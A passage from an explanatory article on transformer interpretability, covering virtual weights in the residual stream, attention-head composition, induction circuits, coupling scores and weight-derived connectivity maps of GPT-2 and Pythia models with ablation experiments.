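Here $\text{emb}(t_i)$ is the vector for the token at position $i$, $\text{pos}(i)$ is a vector for the position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what component $c$ adds there. The sum runs over every component in the layers below. Some models have no $\text{pos}$ term and bring position into the attention calculation instead. The equation is exact, so anyone who records each component's output on a given text can recover the stream by adding up the terms, apart from rounding error.

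A later component receives only the sum of the earlier components' outputs, but researchers can still separate the contributions because the component's first operation on that sum is linear. Elhage and colleagues point out that this linearity is unusual. Even ResNets, the closest architecture in wide use, apply a nonlinear function either on the stream or whenever a layer reads from it.

### Virtual weights

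The simplest component is a single MLP neuron. It takes the inner product of the stream with a fixed vector $r$, applies a nonlinear function to the result, and adds that number times another fixed vector $w$ to the stream. It therefore reads along one direction and writes along one direction. For a later neuron with read vector $r$, the inner product distributes over the sum:

$$r \cdot x = r \cdot \text{emb} + r \cdot \text{pos} + \sum_c r \cdot \Delta_c.$$

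If $c$ is itself a neuron with activation $s_c$ and write vector $w_c$, its term is $s_c\,(r \cdot w_c)$, where $r \cdot w_c$ is the virtual weight from the writer to the reader. As with a synaptic strength, multiplying the virtual weight by the writer's activity gives the writer's contribution to the reader's input. The model stores $w_c$ in one layer and $r$ in another, perhaps dozens of layers later, but it doesn't store their product, so anyone who wants the virtual weight has to calculate it. For components that read and write along many directions, the virtual weight becomes a matrix, the reader's input matrix times the writer's output matrix.

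A stream of three dimensions is enough to see this working. Suppose one writer has direction $w_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and activation 2, and another has direction $w_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and activation 1. If the stream contains nothing else, it equals

$$2\,(1, 0, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.6, 0.8, 0).$$

Two readers, $r_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $r_2 = (0, 1, 0)$, take their input from it:

| | Virtual weight from $w_1$ | Virtual weight from $w_2$ | Total input |
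|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ | 1 | 0.6 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.6 |
| $r_2$ | 0 | 0.8 | 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |

The writer $w_1$ reaches $r_1$ at full strength but doesn't reach $r_2$, because $w_1$ and $r_2$ are at right angles. The writer $w_2$ reaches both readers. The reader $r_1$ receives 2 from $w_1$ and 0.6 from $w_2$, but only as a total of 2.6. It would respond the same way if $w_2$ had an activation of 0 and $w_1$ had an activation of 2.6.

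### Rotating the stream

Now rotate the whole space, so that every vector $(a, b, c)$ becomes $(0.6a + 0.8b,\; -0.8a + 0.6b,\; c)$. The writers become $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 0)$, the readers become $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, and the stream becomes $(2.2, -1.6, 0)$. The first reader receives $0.6 \times 2.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2.6$, and the second receives $0.8 \times 2.2 - 0.6 \times 1.6 = 0.8$. The four virtual weights are still 1, 0.6, 0 and 0.8. The same is true of any rotation $Q$, since

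$$(Qr) \cdot (Qw) = r^\top Q^\top Q\, w = r \cdot w.$$

Before the rotation, $w_1$ had a coordinate to itself and $w_2$ was a mixture of two. Afterwards it is the other way round. Which writer looks "pure" is therefore a fact about the axes and not about the model, and asking what the 200th coordinate of the stream stands for is usually a mistake. (Usually, because training can make particular coordinates stand out anyway. In GPT-2, coordinates 138 and 447 have the largest activity of all.)

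*ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, explains that the embeddings, every layer and the final output matrix must all share the rotation. In models that use LayerNorm, the rescaling step before each read also subtracts the average of the coordinates. That subtraction singles out the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so some rotations change the model's output. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices before rotating.

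MLP neurons differ from coordinates of the residual stream because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and a rotation would mix them before it acts. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a strong version of this for idealised networks. If two networks solve a hard enough task with no spare units, and their activities match up to a linear map in two adjacent layers, then their individual units must also match. This is a reason to treat a neuron, but not a coordinate of the stream, as a node in a circuit diagram.

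### What an attention head reads and writes

An attention head works on more than one position, so it needs more than two vectors. Let $d$ be the width of the stream and $d_h$ the head's much smaller internal width (768 and 64 in GPT-2 small). The head has four matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, each of size $d \times d_h$. At position $i$ it computes a query, $W_Q^\top x_i$, and compares it with a key, $W_K^\top x_j$, from each position $j$ up to and including $i$. The score for the pair is

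$$\ell_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_Q W_K^\top x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

A softmax function turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and add up to 1 for each $i$. The head then adds

$$\Delta(i) = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V^\top x_j$$

to the stream at position $i$. The four matrices matter only through two products, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top$. These are the query-key and output-value circuits in matrix form. Both are $d \times d$, but neither has rank above $d_h$, so what a GPT-2 small head copies from a position depends on at most 64 of the 768 dimensions there.

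Separating where a head attends from what it copies can cause errors. Elhage and colleagues found one-layer models in which a head had learned that "keep" earlier in the text makes "mind" likely after "in", and "bay" likely after "at". Attention from "in" or "at" back to "keep" depends on $W_{QK}$. Once the head attends to "keep", its effect on the output depends only on $W_{OV}$, which raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. These errors are good evidence for the decomposition because it predicts that a single head will make them.

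### How one head feeds another

Heads in the same layer all read the same stream and cannot affect one another within that layer. A head in a later layer can receive an earlier head's output through its query, key or value, since all three are computed from the stream.

To see this for the attention scores, split the stream at each position into the earlier head's write $u$ and everything else, $\bar{x}$. Leaving out the factor $\sqrt{d_h}$, the later head's score is

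$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j + \bar{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\, \bar{x}_j + u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j.$$

The term with only $u_j$ is key composition, where the earlier head has changed how position $j$ matches other positions' queries. The term with only $u_i$ is query composition, where the earlier head has changed what position $i$ matches. In the last term, the earlier head affects both the query and the key. Wang proves that this term's normalised strength can't exceed that of either one-sided connection, so it doesn't need a separate edge.

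Value composition doesn't change the later head's attention scores, but the information that head copies includes what the earlier head wrote. The two copying steps are equivalent to a single step with attention pattern $A^{\text{later}} A^{\text{earlier}}$ and matrix $W_{OV}^{\text{later}} W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, a head that attends to the previous clause and one that attends to a clause's subject could combine to fetch the subject of the previous clause. The number of possible virtual heads grows with the square of the number of layers. In the researchers' two-layer model, removing every virtual head at once had little effect on the loss, but they speculate that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

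The induction head works by key composition. When A is followed by B and later returns, the record that the previous-token head has left at B's position is $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_A$, where $e_A$ is the embedding of A. When the induction head works at the second A, its query comes from $e_A$. The score it gives to B's position therefore includes

$$e_A^\top\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_A.$$

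The product in the middle is a matrix of virtual weights between the two heads. For induction to work with any token, this expression must be large when the tokens on either side are the same and small when they differ. The induction head's own $W_{OV}$ must then turn B's embedding into a higher score for B as the next token.

Both requirements concern weights, so Elhage and colleagues could check them without running the model on any text. They used the share of positive eigenvalues as a rough measure of whether a matrix maps tokens to themselves. Every induction head in their two-layer model was at the extreme for both requirements. They had originally noticed these heads because of their strong key composition, but that did not guarantee this result, since a strong connection could have had negative eigenvalues. They admit the measure is imperfect, because a matrix can have only positive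 eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

Two heads are the minimum for an induction circuit, and trained models can involve more components. A bug affected Elhage and colleagues' original diagram of composition strengths, and the corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found a larger departure from the two-head circuit. They trained two-layer transformers with MLPs on sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. In the networks that learned induction, the second attention layer got its queries, keys and values mainly through the first MLP, even though an induction head doesn't need an MLP. Because the MLP is nonlinear, no single product of matrices describes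 the link between the two heads.

### A diagram in which every wire exists

A transformer's design fixes which edges are possible, so the model learns only by changing the sizes of the virtual weights. These weights are not zero even before training. For two vectors of length 1 pointing in random directions, the squared virtual weight averages $1/d$, so a typical virtual weight in a 768-dimensional stream has a size of about 0.036. Training makes some virtual weights much larger and others even smaller, as Wang's measurements confirm.

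A virtual weight near zero is the closest thing a transformer has to a missing synapse. It means that the reader's direction is almost at right angles to the writer's, as with $w_1$ and $r_2$. Anatomists can argue about whether two cells touch, which is a physical fact, but virtual weights have no natural cut-off, so anyone who calls a weight of 0.03 "absent" has to choose a threshold and justify it.

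As in the worm, one component can affect another indirectly even when they have no direct connection. The sum over routes is infinite in the worm because its neurons form loops, but it is finite for one pass through a transformer because signals only move up the layers. For example, if a model has two layers of 12 heads and no MLPs, its output is a sum of contributions from exactly 169 paths, provided the attention patterns are held at the values they took on some text and normalisation is ignored. One path runs straight from the embedding to the output, 24 pass through a single head, and 144 pass through one head in each layer. The direct path can only use the current token to predict the next one, so a model can use it to store the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

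### The rank limit

Synapses can change one at a time. Virtual weights can't, since each is a product of two vectors that also take part in many others. Put the read vectors in the rows of a matrix $R$ and the write vectors in the columns of a matrix $W$. The table of virtual weights is then

$$V = RW, \qquad \text{rank}(V) \le d,$$

because everything passes through $d$ numbers on the way.

The width of the residual stream severely restricts the virtual weights between layers. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, with 3,072 MLP neurons in each. The 18,432 neurons in the first six layers can write to the 18,432 in the last six through a 768-dimensional stream, which makes about 340 million virtual weights. A matrix of that size with rank 768 has only about 28 million degrees of freedom, so training could set roughly 8% of the entries freely, and those would determine the rest. The mismatch grows with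 depth. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, each side has 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Suppose a residual stream has three dimensions, and each of four writers needs to send a signal to its own reader without affecting the other three. The table of virtual weights would have to be the 4-by-4 identity matrix, which has rank 4, so a three-dimensional stream cannot implement it. One compromise is to point the four writers at the corners of a regular tetrahedron and give each reader the same direction as its writer. Each writer then has a virtual weight of 1 to its own reader and −1/3 to each of the others. If one writer is active, the other three readers get a small negative input, which is harmless if they respond only to positive ones. If two writers are equally active, each of their readers receives 2/3 of the intended input.

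The compromise does much less harm in a wide stream, because a space of many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles, but the unwanted entries are still there. The V1–V2 subspace also amounted to a matrix of low rank, but Semedo and colleagues had to discover that limit by recording from neurons, and it applied to one pair of brain areas. In a transformer, the limit follows from the design and applies to all the components together.

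### Normalisation, erasure and movement

So far the readers have taken their input from the stream as it stands. In real transformers a layer first normalises it:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the coordinates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. Subtracting $\mu$, multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding $\beta$ are fixed steps, so researchers can absorb them into the weights and biases of the component that reads the stream. They cannot absorb the division by $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ depends on everything in the stream.

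The earlier example shows the effect under RMSNorm, the variant that divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and skips the subtraction. For the stream $(2.6, 0.8, 0)$ the divisor is about 1.57, so the readers receive 1.66 and 0.51. Adding a third writer with direction $(0, 0, 1)$ and activation 3 raises the divisor to 2.34, even though its virtual weight to both readers is exactly zero. The readers then receive 1.11 and 0.34, about a third less than before. So a writer can directly affect a reader even when the virtual weight between them is zero. But the new writer can only reduce both inputs by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

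Normalisation also makes the effect of a write depend on the layer's depth. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the stream grows as components add to it, so each new write is smaller relative to what has accumulated. A late layer therefore changes the normalised stream less than an early layer that adds a vector of the same length.

Researchers usually treat LayerNorm's divisor $\sigma$ as a constant, fixed at its value on the given text. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much error this introduces. For each attention head in GPT-2 small, they estimated its direct effect on the score of the correct next token with $\sigma$ frozen. They then subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream, let the model renormalise, and recorded the actual change in the score. On average, the estimates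 were off by 49% of the true effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. They also made versions of GPT-2 in which $\sigma$ is constant, by replacing one normalisation step at a time and retraining briefly after each. In the GPT-2 small version, the error fell to zero.

The retrained models predict text almost as well as the originals, with losses 0.03 to 0.1 higher on a filtered collection of texts, although the largest performed very badly on a handful of unfiltered texts. GPT-2 at this scale therefore has little need for the division by $\sigma$, which makes it harder to add up what each component contributes. An explanation of a retrained copy may not fully apply to the original, because Baroni and colleagues found that their internals were similar but not identical. The largest model they tried has 1.5 billion parameters, and leading models are still trained with normalisation.

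Components can also erase what others have written. A neuron between the writers and readers in the example can do this if it has read vector $(1, 0, 0)$, write vector $(-1, 0, 0)$ and a nonlinearity that passes positive numbers unchanged. Without normalisation, it reads 2.6 and adds $(-2.6, 0, 0)$, which leaves $(0, 0.8, 0)$, so $r_1$ receives nothing. The virtual weight from $w_1$ to $r_1$ is still 1, but the indirect route through the neuron contributes −1 and cancels it. The contribution from $w_2$ to $r_1$ disappears too, because the neuron removes whatever lies along its direction, regardless of the source.

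Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such erasure in trained models. Some MLP neurons have read and write vectors that point in nearly opposite directions, and some heads attend mainly to their own position and write back something close to the negative of what they read. They suggest that this may free up room in a crowded stream, but note that these components might erase only under certain conditions. We can't tell from the weights alone whether a component is clearing space in general or doing a specific computation that happens to involve subtraction.

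Finally, virtual weights between MLP neurons connect a writer and a reader at the same token position. To get from position $j$ to position $i$, a signal has to go through an attention head. A writer with activation $s$ and direction $w$ at position $j$ then contributes

$$s \, A_{ij}\, \left(r^\top W_{OV}\, w\right)$$

to a reader at position $i$. The part in brackets is fixed once training ends. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is not, because the head recomputes it for every text. The induction head's virtual weights to the previous-token head are the same whether or not a text contains any repetition, but the route from B to the second A opens only when A comes round again. In the crab's ganglion, neuromodulators also select among connections that are always present, over seconds to hours. Attention selects afresh at every token, and it does so on the basis of what the stream itself contains.

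### Models that no longer use a plain sum

Some recent models have changed the stream itself. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a stream that has been widened into several parallel ones. If the rows of $X_l$ are the parallel streams before sublayer $l$, and $F_l$ is what the sublayer computes, then

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l).$$

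$A_l$ combines the streams into one input, $C_l$ distributes the output among the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. All three depend partly on the current token.

Virtual weights survive this change with an extra factor. Following a write from sublayer $l$ up to a later sublayer $m$ gives

$$(r \cdot w) \times \left(A_m B_{m-1} \cdots B_{l+1} C_l\right),$$

where the bracket works out to a single number. DeepSeek's design keeps every entry in it positive, so the factor can weaken or strengthen a connection but never reverse its sign. It does allow a connection to be almost missing for a new reason. A writer and a reader may be perfectly aligned but use different streams. The rank limit also rises, from the width of one stream to the width of all of them together, which in the smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, means from 4,096 to 16,384.

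Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found that a typical sublayer in that model reads from and writes to about two of the four streams, and that the same stream dominates for roughly nine tokens in ten. The dominant stream changes with depth. The streams hardly mix in the upper half of the model, where switching the mixing off raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9%, compared with 41% in the lower half. Even in the lower half, the mixing barely needs to vary from token to token. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each mixing matrix with its average over many texts, perplexity rose by 0.2%. This suggests that one fixed number could stand in for much of the extra factor when calculating virtual weights in such a model. They did not try fixing the read and write weights in the same way, so the rest of the factor may vary more.

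*Attention Residuals* (Chen et al., 2026) moves further from the plain sum by letting each layer apply attention to the outputs of earlier layers, much as a head applies it to earlier positions. In a test on a model with 48 billion parameters, outputs became more even in size across depth. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the model learns which earlier outputs to read instead of having to add them all equally. A layer can then give an earlier output almost no weight on one text and a great deal on another, whatever the angle between the layer's direction and the output's. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. Attention over depth raises a similar problem, because the virtual weight must then be multiplied by an attention weight that can be found only by running the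 model.

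## Mapping a transformer's possible connections from its weights

To map a worm's synapses, anatomists have to slice and photograph the animal. A transformer's virtual weights are products of matrices already in the model file, so a computer can calculate them all without running the model. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "structural connectome" of a language model, a term borrowed from anatomy. The researchers sorted the model's features into groups. For each pair of groups, they averaged the cosines between the directions that features in earlier layers write and the directions that features in later layers read.

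An average like this has a value for nearly every pair of groups, so it rules out far fewer possible connections than a connectome does. To get closer to a connectome, researchers need a score for each pair of components, a standard for calling a score high, and evidence that high-scoring pairs affect what the model does.

### Scoring one pair

Let $W$ be a writer's output matrix and $R$ a later reader's input matrix. Their coupling coefficient is

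$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is the overall size of the virtual weights between the two components. Elhage and colleagues introduced this ratio for pairs of attention heads as the "composition score", and Wang extended it to every kind of writer and reader. For two MLP neurons it is simply the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads.

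Doubling a writer's weights doubles its effect on the reader but leaves $C$ unchanged, because the numerator and denominator both double. The coefficient therefore measures how well two components align, regardless of how large a signal passes between them.

A head can read and write along many directions, some more strongly than others. Let $q_\ell$ be the share of the writer's total squared weight that lies on its $\ell$-th output direction, $p_k$ the same share for the reader's $k$-th input direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ the angle between the two. Wang proves that

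$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

Suppose a writer has 90% of its squared weight on one direction and 10% on another, and the reader is a neuron with a single direction. $C^2$ is 0.9 if the reader's direction matches the strong one and 0.1 if it matches the weak one, even though both matches are equally exact.

The formula also gives the score expected by chance. The squared cosine between a random direction and any fixed one averages $1/d$, as with the virtual weights of an untrained model, because a random unit vector's $d$ squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average. $C^2$ is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so it also averages exactly $1/d$ when one side's orientation is random, whatever the two matrices' strengths along their own directions.

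Two components can be well connected and still score at chance. If $R$ and $W$ are both the identity matrix, the reader receives everything the writer sends, yet $C^2$ is still $1/d$. The coefficient is high only when both components concentrate their weight on the same few directions.

### Narrow channels between heads

The score worked well in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer models but less well in larger ones. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried it on GPT-2 small, where earlier experiments had already shown which heads interact in the task with two names. Those pairs did not reliably score higher than a head paired with a random one, probably because each head in GPT-2 small has 64 directions and averaging over them can hide a signal that uses only one.

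Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix into 64 parts by singular value decomposition:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top.$$

Each part reads along one direction, $v_i$, and writes along another, $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. The scores of individual parts were much clearer. For example, one of the 64 parts of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from 0) scored five standard deviations above the average with mover head 9.9. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant part each. A head that detects repeated names had two parts that scored highly with the inhibition heads. These parts form channels of one and two dimensions in a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

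To check that the channels mattered, Merullo and colleagues deleted single parts and measured how much more the mover head attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Deleting the best-scoring part of one inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, although deleting head 7.3's had little effect. They also tried keeping only one part of each inhibition head. The difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the best-scoring parts, and to 0.04 when they kept each head's strongest part (the one with the largest $s_i$). So the inhibition signal does not travel along the directions in which these heads write most strongly.

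The one-dimensional channel carries a name's position. Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a point along this dimension. Moving the point one way made the mover head avoid the name that came first, and moving it the other way made it avoid the second. This worked regardless of the names, since the replacement output contained no information about them.

A narrow channel can also explain why a model fails. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, then a shuffled copy with one object missing, and had it name the missing object. The channels of three inhibition heads together form a three-dimensional space, and different regions made the mover head attend to different positions in the list. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up. When the researchers set the heads' output to the right region, accuracy rose from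 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, it rose to about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four.

The method failed for the connection from the previous-token head to the induction head, where no single part stood out. This may be because an induction circuit has to pass on the identity of any token, which takes many dimensions, while inhibition only has to distinguish a few positions. If so, the original whole-matrix score should suit induction circuits better. Some evidence supports this. Makou and colleagues found that heads with an induction head's attention pattern have higher key-composition scores with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers do.

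Merullo and colleagues also used the scores to look for circuits. Starting from the known channel of one inhibition head, they could identify much of the name circuit from the weights, though they judged by eye which heads stood out, and their starting point came from experiments on the running model. They then searched for unknown connections into mover head 9.9 and found four high-scoring heads. The strongest was head 8.3, which tends to attend to plausible continuations of the text. Deleting the head's highest-scoring part changed the inhibition measure by less than 0.01, and adding that part's output to the stream shifted the mover head's attention slightly and inconsistently. The function of head 8.3 remained uncertain.

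### The choice of score

Splitting heads into parts is one response to the noisy scores. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, ignore how strongly a head uses each of its directions and ask only how much two heads' subspaces overlap. Their score is

$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the two subspaces, found by matching the closest pair of directions, then the next closest at right angles to it, and so on. If two heads share exactly five directions and the rest are perpendicular, the score is 5.

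In GPT-2 small, the overlap-based score and the composition score rank head pairs similarly overall, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. But wiring diagrams show only the highest-scoring pairs, and among pairs in the top 3% on either score, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. The two scores therefore produce very different diagrams. More of the top connections join heads from the name circuit in the overlap-based diagram than in the one based on the composition score.

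This favours the overlap score, as does Merullo and colleagues' finding that inhibition uses weak directions. But strength matters to what a head does. Wang points out that a direction a head can read into its keys has no effect if its queries never match that direction. The composition score gives such a direction no weight, whereas a score based on the key matrix alone counts it in full. Neither score is the true strength of a connection, so a wiring diagram drawn from the weights must state which score it uses.

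### A map of every pair

Wang calculated the coupling coefficient between every writer and every later reader in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small has about 633 million such connections, counting heads, individual MLP neurons and the matrices at the model's input and output. On one consumer graphics card, the calculation takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B, which has 134 billion connections.

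In trained models, 70% to 89% of attention-head pairs, depending on the model, score more than two standard deviations above or below the value expected by chance, averaged over key, query and value composition. Only 4% to 6% do in randomly initialised models, so training produces the pattern. It makes some pairs more aligned than chance would predict and others closer to perpendicular. In GPT-2 small, 55% of key-composition pairs are more aligned and 34% are closer to perpendicular. For value composition, 65% are closer to perpendicular.

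Wang calls the pairs below chance "avoidant". In Pythia-160m, whose training checkpoints are public, 61% of key-composition pairs were already above chance after 1,000 steps, and almost none were below. The avoidant pairs appeared later, and their number kept increasing until the end of training.

MLP neurons give a sparser map. Most of the 623 million neuron pairs in GPT-2 small are connected about as weakly as chance would produce, but a small fraction are connected strongly. The model has 140,927 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.2, whereas random directions would produce about 14. It has 2,066 pairs at 0.5 or above, where none would be expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activity of the two neurons in these strongest pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so the model uses at least some of these connections.

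In GPT-2 small, 47% of connections between attention heads score significantly above chance, far more than the 9% of possible synaptic connections that exist in the worm's head. Wang therefore uses a stricter standard to map the heads, comparing each connection with others of the same type that span the same number of layers and selecting those with exceptionally high scores, aiming for at most 5% false discoveries. This leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates, or 3.7%.

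The graph looks as sparse as a connectome partly because the statistical method leaves out more than nine-tenths of the above-chance connections. The method also assumes that most connections in each comparison group are background. Wang estimates the background's spread from medians, which a few extreme scores hardly affect. There are good reasons to use medians here, but using an ordinary mean and standard deviation instead would have removed 61% of the selected connections.

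The selected connections do have a recognisable structure, and they often span many layers. About 6% of head pairs in adjacent layers have at least one selected connection, compared with 11% to 14% of pairs seven or more layers apart. A standard algorithm for finding densely connected groups sorts most of GPT-2 small's 144 heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the model's 12 layers. One community of 30 heads includes all five of the model's best-known induction heads. Among the components that write to each of these five, the previous-token head 4.11 has the highest key-composition score. Wang gave the algorithm no information about induction, so this is good evidence that the map contains real information about circuits.

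### Removing a community

In the worm, the connectome's modules matched the modules in the signalling data poorly. Wang tested the transformer's community more directly by removing its heads. Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The model can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying, so the drop in its prediction error from the first block to the second measures how well it copies. To remove a head, Wang replaced its output with the average output, which leaves a constant contribution but no information about the text.

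Removing all 30 heads in GPT-2 small eliminated 94.7% of the copying, while removing the five induction heads eliminated only 60.8%, so some of the other 25 heads must contribute. Removing those 25 alone eliminated 72.9%. The effects of the two sets overlap, since 60.8% and 72.9% add up to well over 100%.

The effects of removing the 25 heads also did not add up. Removing previous-token head 4.11 alone reduced copying by 1.9%, and removing the other 24 reduced it by 13.5%, but removing all 25 reduced it by 72.9%. Apparently, either head 4.11 or the other 24 can support most of the copying when the other is removed. Removing heads one at a time would therefore have made head 4.11 seem almost irrelevant, even though the weights connect it more strongly than any other head to the keys of the induction heads.

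This is the best evidence that the map adds something to the study of single heads. But researchers already knew that the induction heads and head 4.11 were important, and Wang doesn't report the effect of removing only these six and leaving the other 24 in place. We therefore can't tell how much of the 94.7% depends on heads that only the map would have picked out.

The results for other models vary in quality. The table gives the share of copying that each removal eliminated.

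| Model | Heads in the community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads, same layers | Random heads from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
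| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100% means that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first one. The results are clear for the two smaller GPT-2 models but not for GPT-Neo, where removing random heads did almost as much damage as removing the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contains more than half of the heads in many layers, so the random sets matched by layer had to include 222 of the community's heads. The control from outside the community shows that the community's 443 heads matter more to copying than other heads do, but 43% of a model's heads is too many to call a circuit.

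Wang also tested part of the neuron map by using the weights to rank neurons by how strongly they couple to the five induction heads in GPT-2 small. Removing the top 1,000 neurons, or 2.7% of the total, eliminated 19.5% of the copying, while removing random neurons from the same layers eliminated 0.1%. Removing only the top 100 eliminated less than 1%, so the ranking found a relevant population of neurons but no small set of crucial ones.

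### Deleting two directions of the stream

The same coefficients can also show which directions of the stream many components share. Wang scored each direction by its total squared coupling to all the heads' matrices and to the input and output matrices, and took the ten directions with the highest totals. From those ten, the two most strongly related to a token's position, relative to its identity, became the target. Wang then deleted them from the stream before every layer:

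$$x \rightarrow x - VV^\top x,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the two directions.

The deletion eliminated 82% to 96% of the copying in six models, while deleting two random directions eliminated at most 3%. Pythia-6.9B lost 89.5% of its copying after the deletion of just two directions from its 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

But the deletion also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats per token. (The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token.) Guessing blindly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats per token. The increase was at least 8.1 nats in all three Pythia models, which left them not only unable to copy but predicting text about as badly as blind guessing.

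The effect was more selective in the GPT-2 models, where the loss rose by 1.3 to 3.4 nats and the error on the first, random block barely changed in two of the three. Deleting the two directions in which the stream varies most eliminated a similar amount of copying in these models and raised the loss by 3.4 to 7.7 nats. This doesn't show that the two directions carry the copied tokens. A previous-token head depends on positional information to attend to the position just before the current one, so removing that information could disable an induction circuit at its first step.

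The Pythia models have no matrix of position vectors, so Wang estimated one by running the models on random tokens. The directions in these models therefore don't come from the weights alone either.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

A strong connection in the weights may also have no function, because training can't set each virtual weight separately when the stream's width is limited. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for these unwanted weights in a trained model. They define an interference weight as a virtual weight between interpretable components that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

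Their transformer has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a wider network trained to produce nearly the same output from more interpretable features, and kept a small correction for the difference. They then wrote out every virtual weight between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs, including those that pass through attention. The original model has 2.9 million parameters, and the expanded version has about 331 million virtual weights.

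For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitals in the training text, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight leading directly from "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

To find out what such a weight does, Turner and colleagues take two measurements. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a token directly to an output, it is approximately

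$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p\,(1-p)\right],$$

where $s$ is 1 when the token is present and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the probability the model gives that output, and the average runs over a large sample of text. Suppose one weight has size 3 but leads to an output with a probability of 0.0001, and another has size 1 and leads to an output with a probability of 0.3. When the token is present, the expression gives about 0.00045 for the larger weight and 0.105 for the smaller one, which is over 200 times as much.

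This is roughly what happens with "utions". Other routes through the model lower its score so much that the increase from "IN" hardly matters. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", which lead to capitalised continuations, with "T" first and "E" second.

A weight's helpfulness is how much the model's average loss rises when the weight is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Since "utions" never follows "IN", a weight that raises its probability there can only do harm, by taking probability from the correct token. Training would presumably have removed this weight if it could have adjusted it independently of the others.

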